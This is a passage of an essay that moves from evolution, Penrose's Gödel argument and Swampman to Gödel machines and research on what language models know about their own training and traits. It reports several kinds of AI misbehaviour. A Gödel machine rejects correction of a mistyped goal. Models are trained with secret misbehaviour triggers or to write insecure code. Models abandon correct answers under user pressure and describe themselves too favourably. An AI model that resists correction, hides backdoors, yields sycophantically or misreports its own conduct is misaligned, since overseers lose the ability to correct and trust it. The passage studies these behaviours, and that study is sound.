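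Another objection is that animals use what they perceive for more than one purpose. Suppose that a stream can be low, medium or high, and that an animal can see only two colours. If the animal only ever drinks, and drinking is safe only at medium, it does best to see green at medium and red at both low and high. But if it must also decide whether to wade across, which is safe only when the stream is low, it can't tell from red whether wading is safe. To serve both purposes, its perception has to distinguish all three levels, and so represent how much water there is. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about world models also supports this objection, since it applies to agents with many goals.

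Prakash and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that changing values make no difference, because both strategies face the same values at any moment. But their model gives the animal the correct values each time. A real animal that starts wading needs some way to get the new values, and it can work them out if it knows how deep the water is.

The theorem would also be an awkward basis for doubting everything we perceive. It assumes that organisms compete for resources, and people learned about natural selection by looking at finches, fossils and pigeons. If perception hid the world completely, they would have no reason to accept that assumption. The more modest conclusion is that experience need not resemble what causes it, just as sugar can taste sweet without its molecules being sweet. That idea is much older than evolutionary theory.

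### Penrose on mathematical insight

The British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose has a narrower doubt. He accepts that natural selection produced human beings, but thinks it could not have produced our mathematical insight if that insight were an *algorithm*, a set of steps a computer could follow. He presented the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

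Penrose's argument begins with a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem covers any fixed set of axioms and rules, F, that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, G would be false. So if F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it cannot prove G, and G is true. A mathematician who sees that F is sound can therefore see that G is true. Penrose concludes that mathematicians cannot be using F, or any other set of rules that they could recognise as sound.

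Mathematicians might still be using rules too complicated for anyone to recognise, and Penrose uses evolution to argue against this. Selection would have had to produce an algorithm for advanced mathematics in people who had no use for it. He also doubts that selection could improve such an algorithm step by step, because changing one instruction usually ruins a program. And a sound algorithm may give the same results as an unsound one in every case our ancestors met, so selection could not favour the sound one. Penrose thinks selection favoured a general ability to understand, which he believes depends on physical processes that no computer can imitate. His argument resembles Wallace's, but it appeals to undiscovered physics instead of a superior intelligence.

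Logicians have mostly rejected the first part. Hilary Putnam had given the standard reply by 1960, when others were already using Gödel's theorem in this way. A mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent (never contradicts itself), then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and for a complicated set of rules there may be no way to find out. The logician Martin Davis pointed out that insight has been a poor guide to consistency, since Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine all published systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

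If mathematicians make mistakes, their minds may be following rules that sometimes produce errors and later correct them. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a computer from following such rules. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, but that the theorems do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is not expected to be infallible.

The evolutionary part of the argument is weak on its own. Penrose agrees with Wright and Pinker that selection favoured a general ability, and that mathematics came later as a by-product. Without Gödel's theorem, he has no good reason to say that this ability can't be an algorithm. His point about fragile programs applies to code where every instruction matters, but a small change to a neural network's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly. The main ideas behind the minimum spanning tree proof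 of November 2026 came from a neural network that runs on ordinary computers and whose weights were found by search. Penrose could object that the network had learned from the writings of human mathematicians, so the proof doesn't show that a search could have got there without them. But the proof does show that an algorithm found by search can produce new mathematical ideas.

### Where evolution still gives reason for doubt

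Darwin's own doubt was narrower and is harder to dismiss. Wollen describes two recent attempts to rebuild Plantinga's argument around it. Tyler McNabb (2015) applies the argument only to metaphysical beliefs. Thomas Crisp (2016) argues that humans kept their capacity for abstract reasoning because it was useful during the Pleistocene ice ages, when survival didn't depend on being right about string theory, relativity or naturalism. He concludes that we can't say how reliable it is on such subjects.

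Crisp's examples differ, though, in how easily a mistake could be found. If relativity were wrong about satellite clocks, engineers would soon notice. Physicists have found no comparable test of string theory. Naturalism is even harder to test, since a theist can accept every observation that a naturalist can. A strong feeling of being right is poor evidence when neither past survival nor present experiments could have exposed a mistake.

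This doubt also applies to theism. Boudry and Vlerick argue that people tend to see purpose and design in nature whether or not it is there, and that belief in a creator fits this tendency. They quote the philosopher Geoff Childers, who says an atheist may wonder whether belief in God is one of the false but adaptive beliefs that Plantinga describes. Darwin similarly distrusted his own conviction that the universe was not the result of chance.

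Common descent has passed tests whose results human instinct could not have produced. In 1982 David Penny and colleagues worked out family trees for the same 11 species from five different proteins. There are 34,459,425 possible trees of this kind for 11 species, yet the five proteins gave similar ones. There would be no reason to expect this if the species were unrelated or if biologists had merely imagined the pattern.

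Explanations of particular human traits seldom face a test like that. The explanation of milk digestion is well supported, but an account of why our ancestors lost their fur, or why people find some argument about God convincing, may have little support beyond sounding plausible. Fitelson and Sober think such differences call for humility about theoretical matters, and that humility is most needed when people explain their own traits.

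## Whether intelligence requires understanding one's origin

For most of the time that clever animals have existed, none of them had any account of their origin. In 2002, researchers in Oxford put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube and gave a New Caledonian crow called Betty a straight piece of wire. In nine of ten trials, she bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket out. She presumably did this without knowing how crows came to exist.

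If intelligence means solving unfamiliar practical problems, Betty the crow is a counterexample to the claim that it requires understanding one's origin. Biologists later saw wild crows of her species routinely bending twigs, so her hooks may owe more to habit than people first thought. But she still had to apply the habit to wire, and knowing about her ancestors would not have helped.

Humans before 1859 achieved a great deal while holding false beliefs about their origin. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2009) writes in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* that people before Darwin thought either that God had created organisms as they are or that organisms had always been that way. This is slightly oversimplified, since Lamarck had argued in 1809 that species change, though he was wrong about how. Isaac Newton asked in his *Opticks*, "Was the Eye contrived without Skill in Opticks?",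 and expected the answer no. He was a leading expert on light, and his mistaken belief about how he came to have eyes did his optics no harm. Using Newton as an example here assumes that intelligence is the ability to explain and prove things.

The Inca rulers claimed descent from the Sun, yet they governed perhaps ten million people and recorded their census on knotted cords. Governing on this scale is evidence of intelligence in the sense of pursuing many goals over a long time, although much of that ability belonged to institutions rather than to any one person.

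If we define intelligence to include understanding one's origin, the dispute is about a word. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) retells William James's story of some campers who walked round a tree to see a squirrel, which kept moving so that its belly always faced them. Whether they went round the squirrel depends on what "went round" means. They were north, east, south and west of it in turn, but never behind it, and once we know this, there is nothing left to find out about the squirrel. This definition of intelligence would also have the awkward consequence that Darwin would have become intelligent only in about 1838, as a result of thinking he had done before he was intelligent.

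### Coming of age

Dawkins avoids this problem in his remark about intelligent life coming of age, because he calls such life intelligent before it knows why it exists. In *The selfish gene* (2009), first published in 1976, he imagines that visitors from space would first ask "Have they discovered evolution yet?" to assess the level of our civilisation.

Understanding its own origin is a sensible measure of a civilisation's level if that level depends on how deep its explanations go, and if the explanation of its own existence is among the deepest. Natural selection does explain a great deal, from eyes to instincts. But one could just as reasonably judge a civilisation by whether it has discovered atoms or stopped fighting wars. Discovery also depends on the available evidence. On a planet with no fossils and only one surviving species, creatures as thoughtful as we are might never work out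 where they came from, and it would be harsh to call them immature.

Dawkins also gives a practical reason for understanding our genes, which is that we may then have a chance "to upset their designs". People did this long before they had heard of genes. Monks and nuns had been choosing to have no children for well over a thousand years, and to do so they only needed to know that sex leads to pregnancy.

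### Knowing why one's mind is reliable

In an older argument, from *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes claims that he cannot have perfect knowledge of anything until he knows that a perfect God made him. He considers people who deny that a powerful God made them. On their view, he is a product of "fate or chance or a long chain of causes and effects". He reasons that the less powerful his original cause, the more likely it is that he is so imperfect as to be deceived all the time.

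The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* explains that Descartes accepts that an atheist can do geometry and grasp its theorems clearly, but denies that this is true knowledge, because the atheist cannot rule out having a defective mind. The argument assumes that true knowledge must withstand every possible doubt, and that only knowing one's maker removes the doubt about one's own mind. By that standard, hardly anyone knows anything. The entry also notes that the doubt does not depend on any particular story about where the mind came from. The doubt is about whether the mind is flawed now, and its origin is only one kind of evidence about that.

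The philosopher Ernest Sosa sets a lower standard. He distinguishes *animal knowledge*, a true belief that comes from a reliable ability, from *reflective knowledge*, which also requires a view of how the belief came about and why the ability can be trusted. In later versions of his theory, this view must also guide the belief, as a good archer's sense of her own skill guides which shots she takes. In one of his examples, a trainee pilot might, on any given morning, be in a real aircraft or a perfect simulator. If she is flying, she has animal knowledge that she is, but she lacks reflective knowledge because she could not tell if she were in the simulator.

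Sosa's condition requires only a little history. The pilot needs to know which building she walked into that morning, but not how her eyes evolved. Someone who wonders whether they see well can have an optician test their eyes. Evolutionary history becomes useful mainly where no such test exists, as with beliefs about God or the ultimate nature of reality.

Hilary Kornblith, a persistent critic of Sosa, doubts that reflection makes people more reliable. For example, the colours of a politician's campaign material affect how much voters trust the politician, but voters who reflect on their opinion tend to find respectable reasons for it and overlook the influence of the colours. Other experiments support Sosa. In one, people solved problems better when they put their reasoning into words. A view of one's own abilities can therefore help, but only if it is accurate, so an invented story about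 one's origin would not help.

### An agent that redesigns itself

An agent trying to improve itself has to predict what a change to itself will do, so it needs to know how it works. It may seem that it must also know how it came to work that way. We can check this against Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), which lists what his theoretical self-rewriting machine would have to know.

The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part deals with the outside world and may be quite mediocre. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting program, the costs of computation, whatever is known about the environment, and the goal, in the form of a utility function *u*. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

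*u*(switch to the new program now) > *u*(keep the present program and go on searching).

When it finds such a pair, the machine switches. The right-hand side accounts for anything better that the searcher might find later, so the machine does not switch just because it has found a small improvement. The axioms can include the starting program without circularity because of Kleene's theorem. The machine can also read its own memory as it runs, except for parts that reading would change, and it can sometimes work out those parts from its code.

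None of the axioms on Schmidhuber's list describes who built the Gödel machine or why. They record its state at the first time step, so it can reason about its own past only back to the moment it was switched on. If a programmer wrote one Gödel machine and lightning happened to assemble an identical one, the two would prove the same theorems and make the same changes to themselves in identical surroundings. An agent can therefore redesign itself knowing only its present design.

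The axioms have to be true, however, and knowing where they came from can help the machine check them. In 1994, Intel's Pentium chips were found to get certain divisions wrong because some entries were missing from a lookup table. A Gödel machine whose axioms described the chip as Intel had intended it could validly prove that a change was an improvement, yet the change could still do harm. If the machine knew that the description came from a design document and not from tests of the finished chip, it would have a reason to test the chip.

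A mistake in the goal is worse, because the machine may change its utility function only if the new one is better according to the old one. If the programmer typed a reward of 3 where she meant a penalty of 3, the machine will reject the correction even if it learns what she meant, because its goal gives no weight to her intent.

Even the machine's knowledge of its present design is only a means to its goal. Schmidhuber notes that if the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that reasons about itself.

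An agent that relies on tests instead of proofs, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, does need a history, but only of its own changes. Schmidhuber's earlier *success-story algorithm* undoes any change to the learner that is not followed by a faster rate of reward. Suppose a learner has run for 40 hours, changing itself after 10 hours and again after 20. It earned 10 points before the first change, 40 between the changes and 50 since the second. It has averaged 2.5 points an hour since the start, 3 since the first change and 2.5 since the second, so the algorithm keeps the first change and undoes the second. The algorithm needs a record of the rewards and the times of the changes, but nothing from before the learner started.

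An agent with unlimited computing power could do without self-knowledge. Schmidhuber compares his machine with AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs a very large class of hypotheses about its surroundings, which may include every one that a computer could simulate, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It has no description of itself, yet under certain conditions its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew its surroundings from the start. Real agents have limited time and memory, so they can gain a great deal by finding out which of their own routines are slow.

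### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagines that lightning destroys him beside a swamp and, by pure coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody notices a difference.

The Swampman case shows that having a history of selection is separate from knowing about it. Newton had such a history but did not know it. Swampman has none, though if asked, he would say that he evolved like everybody else. If he could watch a film of the lightning that created him, he could learn how he arose and understand his origin better than Newton understood his own, even though Swampman has no ancestors.

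Davidson thought Swampman would at first have no thoughts and mean nothing by his words. He can't recognise Davidson's friends, for instance, because he has never met them. In a footnote Davidson adds that Swampman only needs time to acquire a history of dealings with the world. Millikan, who had described a similar accidental double in 1984, thinks Swampman's lack of ancestors matters too.

Her reason comes from a theory of what determines what a thought is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) introduces the problem with a woman called Joan, who sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. If a belief were about whatever causes it, Joan's belief would be about cats or small foxes, and she would be right. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever be wrong.

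Selection offers an explanation of how a thought can be mistaken, because it gives things functions that they can fail to perform. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because selection preserved earlier hearts for pumping it. Similarly, a state of Joan's brain may have the function of registering cats, because registering cats is why the state exists. If a fox triggers it, the state has failed to perform its function and Joan has made a mistake. Most philosophers who hold this view count learning as a kind of selection, since nobody inherits a concept of telephones. Godfrey-Smith (1998) says in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* that these theories are controversial because they make an organism's present thoughts depend on its history.

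On this theory, a thinker must have a certain history to have thoughts, but it need not know that history, which is only one of the things it might think about. Davidson compared mental states to sunburn. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, but you can have sunburn without knowing what caused it. Similarly, a frog can register food without knowing anything about the earlier frogs whose survival gave its brain that function.

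Millikan concludes that Swampman does not think. Nothing selected his organs, she argues, so they are not for anything. If his brain makes good "cannibal soup", she writes, that is as much its function as thinking. Nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so his supposed thoughts are neither true nor false.

Many people find this hard to believe, because Swampman would cross a busy road safely, and the natural explanation is that he believes a car is coming. Some philosophers keep the link between thought and function but define functions without reference to history. Bence Nanay, for example, holds that a trait's function is whatever would help the organism if the trait did it, so Swampman's eyes have a function from his first moment.

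Evolutionary history may also fail to settle what a thought is about. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly. Karen Neander argued that the frog's brain registers small, dark, moving things, because its eyes respond to them. Millikan appeals to the same history but says the brain registers frog food, because food kept the frog's ancestors alive.

Millikan answers the intuition that Swampman thinks by comparing thought with water. In 1700 nobody knew that water was H₂O, so people could imagine water made of something else, but they would have been imagining a different substance. If thoughts depend on a history of selection, our intuition about Swampman is a similar mistake. The comparison is less convincing than it looks. Chemists discovered what water is by experiment, but no experiment on Swampman could show that he lacks thoughts, because he would behave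 exactly as Davidson would have done. He is intelligent from the start by any definition based on what someone can do. If Millikan is right that he has no thoughts, he would not gain any by watching the film of the lightning.

### What knowledge of one's origin adds

A mind can be intelligent without knowing its origin, but the knowledge can help it find its own biases. Someone who underestimates the height of a cliff may die, while overestimating it only leads to a longer route. The psychologists Russell Jackson and Lawrence Cormack reasoned in 2007 that selection should have made people tend to overestimate heights, especially from the top, because climbing down is more dangerous than climbing up. When volunteers judged heights from above and from below, they overestimated more from above. Someone who had never heard of evolution could have found this error with a tape measure, but thinking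 about selection gave the researchers a reason to compare the two views.

Understanding its origin can also help a mind predict where its faculties will fail, though knowing their present design often works as well or better. In the 1660s the French physicist Edme Mariotte noticed, while dissecting eyes, that the optic nerve does not enter at the centre. To test what happens to light that falls on that spot, he fixed paper discs to a wall and found that one vanished when he looked slightly to the side. He had used anatomy to discover the blind spot in every human eye, two centuries before Darwin published his theory of evolution.

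Even when we don't know how a faculty works, we can ask what conditions selection shaped it in and be careful about relying on it in others. Our sense of balance, for example, evolved in animals whose turns lasted seconds. In a long, steady turn inside cloud, a pilot stops feeling the turn and may crash by trusting the feeling that the aircraft is level. Physiologists can explain that this happens because fluid in the inner ear catches up with the turning head. But someone who knew only how our ancestors lived would still have a reason to put an instrument in the cockpit.

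Knowledge of the process that makes one's successors is most valuable for changing that process. Tay–Sachs disease kills children who inherit a faulty copy of a certain gene from each parent. People with one faulty copy are healthy, so they can't discover the danger from their own health. If two of them have a child, the child has a one in four chance of having the disease. Since the 1970s, couples who understand this have used blood and genetic tests to avoid having affected children, and births of children with the disease among Jews in North America have fallen by more than 90 per cent. The couples needed to know how inheritance works, but not how their own ancestors came to carry the mutation. Geneticists still disagree about whether chance or selection made it common.

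## What trained AI systems know about how they were made

Unlike natural selection, which never rewarded our ancestors for describing it, pretraining rewards a model for predicting textbooks and research papers about how engineers train such models. Current models therefore easily reach the first two grades of understanding one's origin, judging by what they can state. They can name the process that made them, explain how it works, and find the mistake in a student's calculation. Leaving aside Searle's doubt about whether any of this is understanding, what they state is true of language models in general, so someone who had read the same books could say it without ever having used the model in question.

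The third grade is explaining one's own traits by the process that produced them, which requires a model to know what those traits are. People learn about their habits partly by living with them. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of the others, so it isn't obvious how it could know that it tends to flatter people or give up too early.

### Three sources of what a model says about itself

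A model can learn about other models from its pretraining text but little about itself, because people wrote most of that text before the model existed. A model that relied only on this text would have to guess its identity from the systems described there. In December 2024, for example, users found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT.

Developers supply missing information about a model's identity. OpenAI says the training data for GPT-5.6 includes public text from the internet and material that its trainers and researchers provide or generate. Such material can include sample conversations in which the assistant gives its name and maker. Developers can also put these facts in the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

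Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced chatbots' standard denial of being conscious to its source, using two families of small models whose makers publish the training text and intermediate versions. The denial was almost absent from the pretraining text, which had 4 trillion words and pieces of words, but common in the sample dialogues that developers used afterwards, which had only about 0.6 billion. Most of the taught self-description disappeared when Šekrst left out the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When asked to keep a diary of its own, the trained model described an ordinary human day.

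These models have at most 1.4 billion weights, so the details may not hold for larger ones. But the reasoning applies to anything that developers teach a model to say about itself. Šekrst points out that this includes denials. If developers trained a model to say that it has no inner life, its saying so is no evidence either way.

The remaining source is introspection, in which an internal state causes the model's report about it. Readers cannot tell from a true statement alone which source it came from. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, because its training included that fact. The model need not have examined its own structure. To detect introspection, experimenters have to ask about something the model could not have learned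 from its pretraining text or its developers.

### Predicting its own next answer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared each model with another model trained on the same facts about it. The researchers asked for a property of an answer the first model had not yet given, such as its second character. If the model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", for example, the correct answer is *u*. The model had to reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

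Before training on their own behaviour, the models predicted their own answers about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them further on 30,000 examples of that behaviour and tested them on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while a GPT-4o trained on the same facts about Llama managed 31.8 per cent. Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being cleverer. The model predicting the other didn't just need more examples either, because its accuracy levelled off after about 10,000.

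In another test, the researchers took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour, but the new examples included no questions about that behaviour. Its predictions still matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the property, much as a person would if asked for the second letter of the first mountain they think of. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, as when they had to predict the length of a response or whether their review of a film would be favourable. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", a behaviour that developers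 care about. Llama's predictions were 74.5 per cent accurate, while those of GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, were 76.5 per cent accurate.

### Describing habits that came from training

Jan Betley and colleagues came closer to the third grade in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They trained GPT-4o further on multiple-choice decisions in which the chosen option was always the riskier gamble. The examples never described this as a liking for risk. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself as bold, while a version trained on safe choices described itself as cautious. Models trained to write code with security holes reported that their code was insecure. Some models trained to misbehave only after a secret trigger could tell that they had one, though they could not normally say what it was.

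An outsider who had read the training examples could have described the models the same way. Under Binder and colleagues' definition, such a report doesn't count as introspection, since it follows from the training data. But the models no longer had access to the examples when they answered. They had to describe their changed behavior, and nobody had trained them to do that.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied the same step with preferences that no one could guess. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random weights for five features of a product. Gregor Samsa, for example, might be choosing a washing machine and care four times as much about noise as about price. Suppose one machine is 25 per cent of the way up the range for noise and 60 per cent for price. Its penalty is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32. Another machine, at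 75 per cent for noise and 10 per cent for price, has a penalty of 0.62, so he chooses the first, which has the lower penalty. The training data contained only choices like this one, not the weights, and the model learned to choose as each character would.

Separately, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model how much each feature mattered to a character and compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices. Early in training, the choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but the answers correlated with the choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never rewarded for its answers.

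A network processes its input in a series of layers. Over time the preferences moved to earlier layers, which seems to be why the reports improved. Atkinson and colleagues think the move put the preferences where the model's existing machinery for describing things could use them. A smaller model with 40 layers never learned to report accurately when training could change all of them, but it did much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered for choosing were also more often the ones that mattered for reporting, which is evidence that the reports came from the preferences themselves.

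Accurate self-description was a fragile by-product in this experiment, since it depended on the model's size and on which layers training changed. The preferences also belonged to fictional characters, so the experiment shows that a model can describe a habit it has acquired, but does not show that the model regards the habit as its own.

### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested introspection more directly by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports changed too. As a network processes text, it computes many numbers called *activations*, which, unlike its weights, vary with the text. Lindsey recorded the activations for a message in capital letters and subtracted those for a control message, which left a pattern that represents something like "capitals". Adding this pattern to the model's activations in another conversation introduces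 the concept without changing the text the model reads.

Researchers told the model that they might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength for injection, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. In the example with capitals, the model reported something unusual, related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

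In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's answer to an unrelated question. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations before that answer, the model accepted the word as intended. So its judgement about whether it had meant to say the word depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail at this, and that they add details about their experience that nobody can check.

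Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how models whose weights anyone can download detect concepts planted in their activity. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found components that respond to a planted concept by suppressing other components that make the model deny detecting one. This circuit was missing after pretraining alone, when the model claimed to detect a concept about 40 per cent of the time whether or not one had been planted. After the rest of its training, it detected 10.8 per cent of concepts planted at one strength and never raised a false alarm. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity behind the model's refusals, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. Training the model to deny having thoughts may therefore have hidden some of what it could report.

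Macar and colleagues also examined OLMo 3.1 32B, whose makers publish the model from each stage of training. The ability to report planted concepts appeared with *preference training*, which shows the model two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. It did not appear when the model learned to imitate good answers. When they repeated preference training themselves, the model reported a concept 14 percentage points more often when one had been planted than when none had. After training on shuffled preferences, the difference was less than one point. Training on any one subject area was enough to produce the ability, and no particular area was necessary.

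Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models where in a text the change had occurred. The prompt contained ten labelled words, and the experimenters planted a concept at one of them or at none. Three models named the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The experimenters traced the reports to a few *attention heads*, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group of 32 influenced whether a model reported a change, and one or two others helped determine which word it named. When the experimenters redirected those one or two heads to a different word, the model often named that word instead. The success rates are inflated because the experimenters kept the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. One model also reported a change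 in over a third of the trials in which there was none.

### Whether detection is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think researchers have drawn conclusions too quickly. For a model's report to count as introspection, they require that the model could not have worked it out from the input alone, and that the model represents its own state as a state rather than merely reacting to it. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would detect many interventions, but nobody would say it monitors itself.

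Singh and colleagues first challenge experiments in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers have computed from its own activations. In one case, the model read short sentences about right and wrong conduct, each with one of two labels, depending on which side of a dividing line the model's activations for it fell. The model then labelled new sentences fairly well, as if it could read its own activations. When Singh and colleagues redrew the line so that it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label. For another set of such labels, a simple classifier that saw only the encoded words, before the network had processed them, did as well as the model.

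Singh and colleagues then tested planted concepts, which a model can't infer from its input. In Lindsey's trials, the model's activations were either normal or altered, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd without knowing what. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two open models that had done well on the original test, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when they were given the option of answering that the prompt was responsible, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

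This shows that the two models do not recognise injection as such, but they may still have some access to their own states. People who feel dizzy often can't tell whether the cause is an ear infection or a drug, yet they are reporting something about themselves. Zou and colleagues similarly argue that detecting an internal anomaly can be a form of introspection. Singh and colleagues allow that a genuine monitor might know the content of its states without knowing where they came from. But their stricter requirement, that the system represent the state as a state, remains unmet because Lindsey tested for this only indirectly.

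Even with perfect access to its activations, a model would learn little about its origin, because activations show what the network is doing now and training happened earlier. Humans did not discover natural selection by introspection either. Introspection could help with the third grade only by identifying the model's traits, and the traits that most need explaining are settled habits.

### What models predict about their usual behaviour

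In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' knowledge of such habits with nine sets of behavioural tests. They used twelve model entries from six companies, counting three of the largest models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each of many exam subjects. The model also predicted these rates. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation *r* between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the predictions follow the behaviour perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give way in any subject, and made the same prediction for "a capable AI assistant".

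| Basis of the prediction | Average *r* |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| The same description, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Its own record in other situations | +0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
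| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. When a model predicted from the exact items, its predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (+0.25 against +0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that these models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves.

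One might object that the models behave so similarly that there is nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the individual share of each model's behaviour as

1 − (*r*ₚ / *c*)²,

where *r*ₚ is the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow even a perfect prediction. If *r*ₚ is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the share is 0.44. On a test of which subjects models find hard, it was only about 0.04, so the objection is fair there. But on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, it reached about 0.97, and the models' knowledge of themselves was no better.

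Models' predictions for themselves differed from their predictions for AI agents in general in one way. On tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Larger models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, though the uncertainty allows for a small improvement.

These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues because the two experiments test different things. A model can work out its answer to a single question while it processes that question. But how often it gives way across a hundred subjects depends on what its weights would do in many separate conversations, and no single run of the network computes that. People have the same trouble knowing how often they interrupt others, and usually have to ask someone else.

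### Whether training could teach accurate self-knowledge

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the answers are generic because neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Pretraining rewards it for predicting what people wrote, mostly about other systems. In preference training, the person comparing two answers about a model's behavior rarely knows which is accurate, and may well prefer the more reassuring one. That preference could also explain why the models describe themselves too favorably.

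Their remark persuasively explains what they found, but self-knowledge can arise without being rewarded. The ability to detect planted concepts came from preferences unrelated to it. Other training may reward some self-knowledge indirectly. For example, a model that earns points for correct sums and can use a calculator does better if it can tell which sums it is likely to get wrong. But that is knowledge about the problem in front of it. It is harder to think of an ordinary task that would reward a model for knowing how often it gives way to users in general.

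A developer could reward such knowledge directly, and Blandfort and Pawar tried this by training four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the rates in their training data, but the training also changed their behaviour. If a model learns to report that it gives way to 30 per cent of objections, but the same training lowers the rate to 20 per cent, its report is out of date. The gains were also narrow. Training on rates improved reports about rates but not predictions from the exact test items, and training on single prompts helped only with single prompts.

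Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to reduce the first problem. They trained a model with eight billion weights to say how its answer to a question would change if the user had not included a hint. The examples all described its behaviour before training. They added a second term to the loss:

loss = error in the explanations + *λ* × change in behaviour.

The second term penalises the model for drifting from its original answers, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. Some drift remained even so. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, although every example had described the old. The figures were 82 per cent for moral judgements about users' stories and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the second term, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. Guo and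 colleagues also altered activations inside the model and found that changes which shifted its answer usually shifted its explanation in the same direction, so the two seem to depend on the same internal processes.

Training can make a model's reports follow its behaviour, at least for one question at a time. Nobody has yet done this for a model's general habits.

The third grade also requires the model to explain how training produced the trait. A model may say that it agrees with users too readily because human raters preferred agreeable answers. Researchers have proposed this explanation for AI assistants in general, and it may be true of this one. But if the model's description of the habit is generic, its explanation probably is too, and it might give the same one even if its developers had trained the habit away. People explain their lack of fur in a similar way, but an engineer can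 test the model's explanation by training two copies, one with the suspected cause and one without.

### Reinventing a training method

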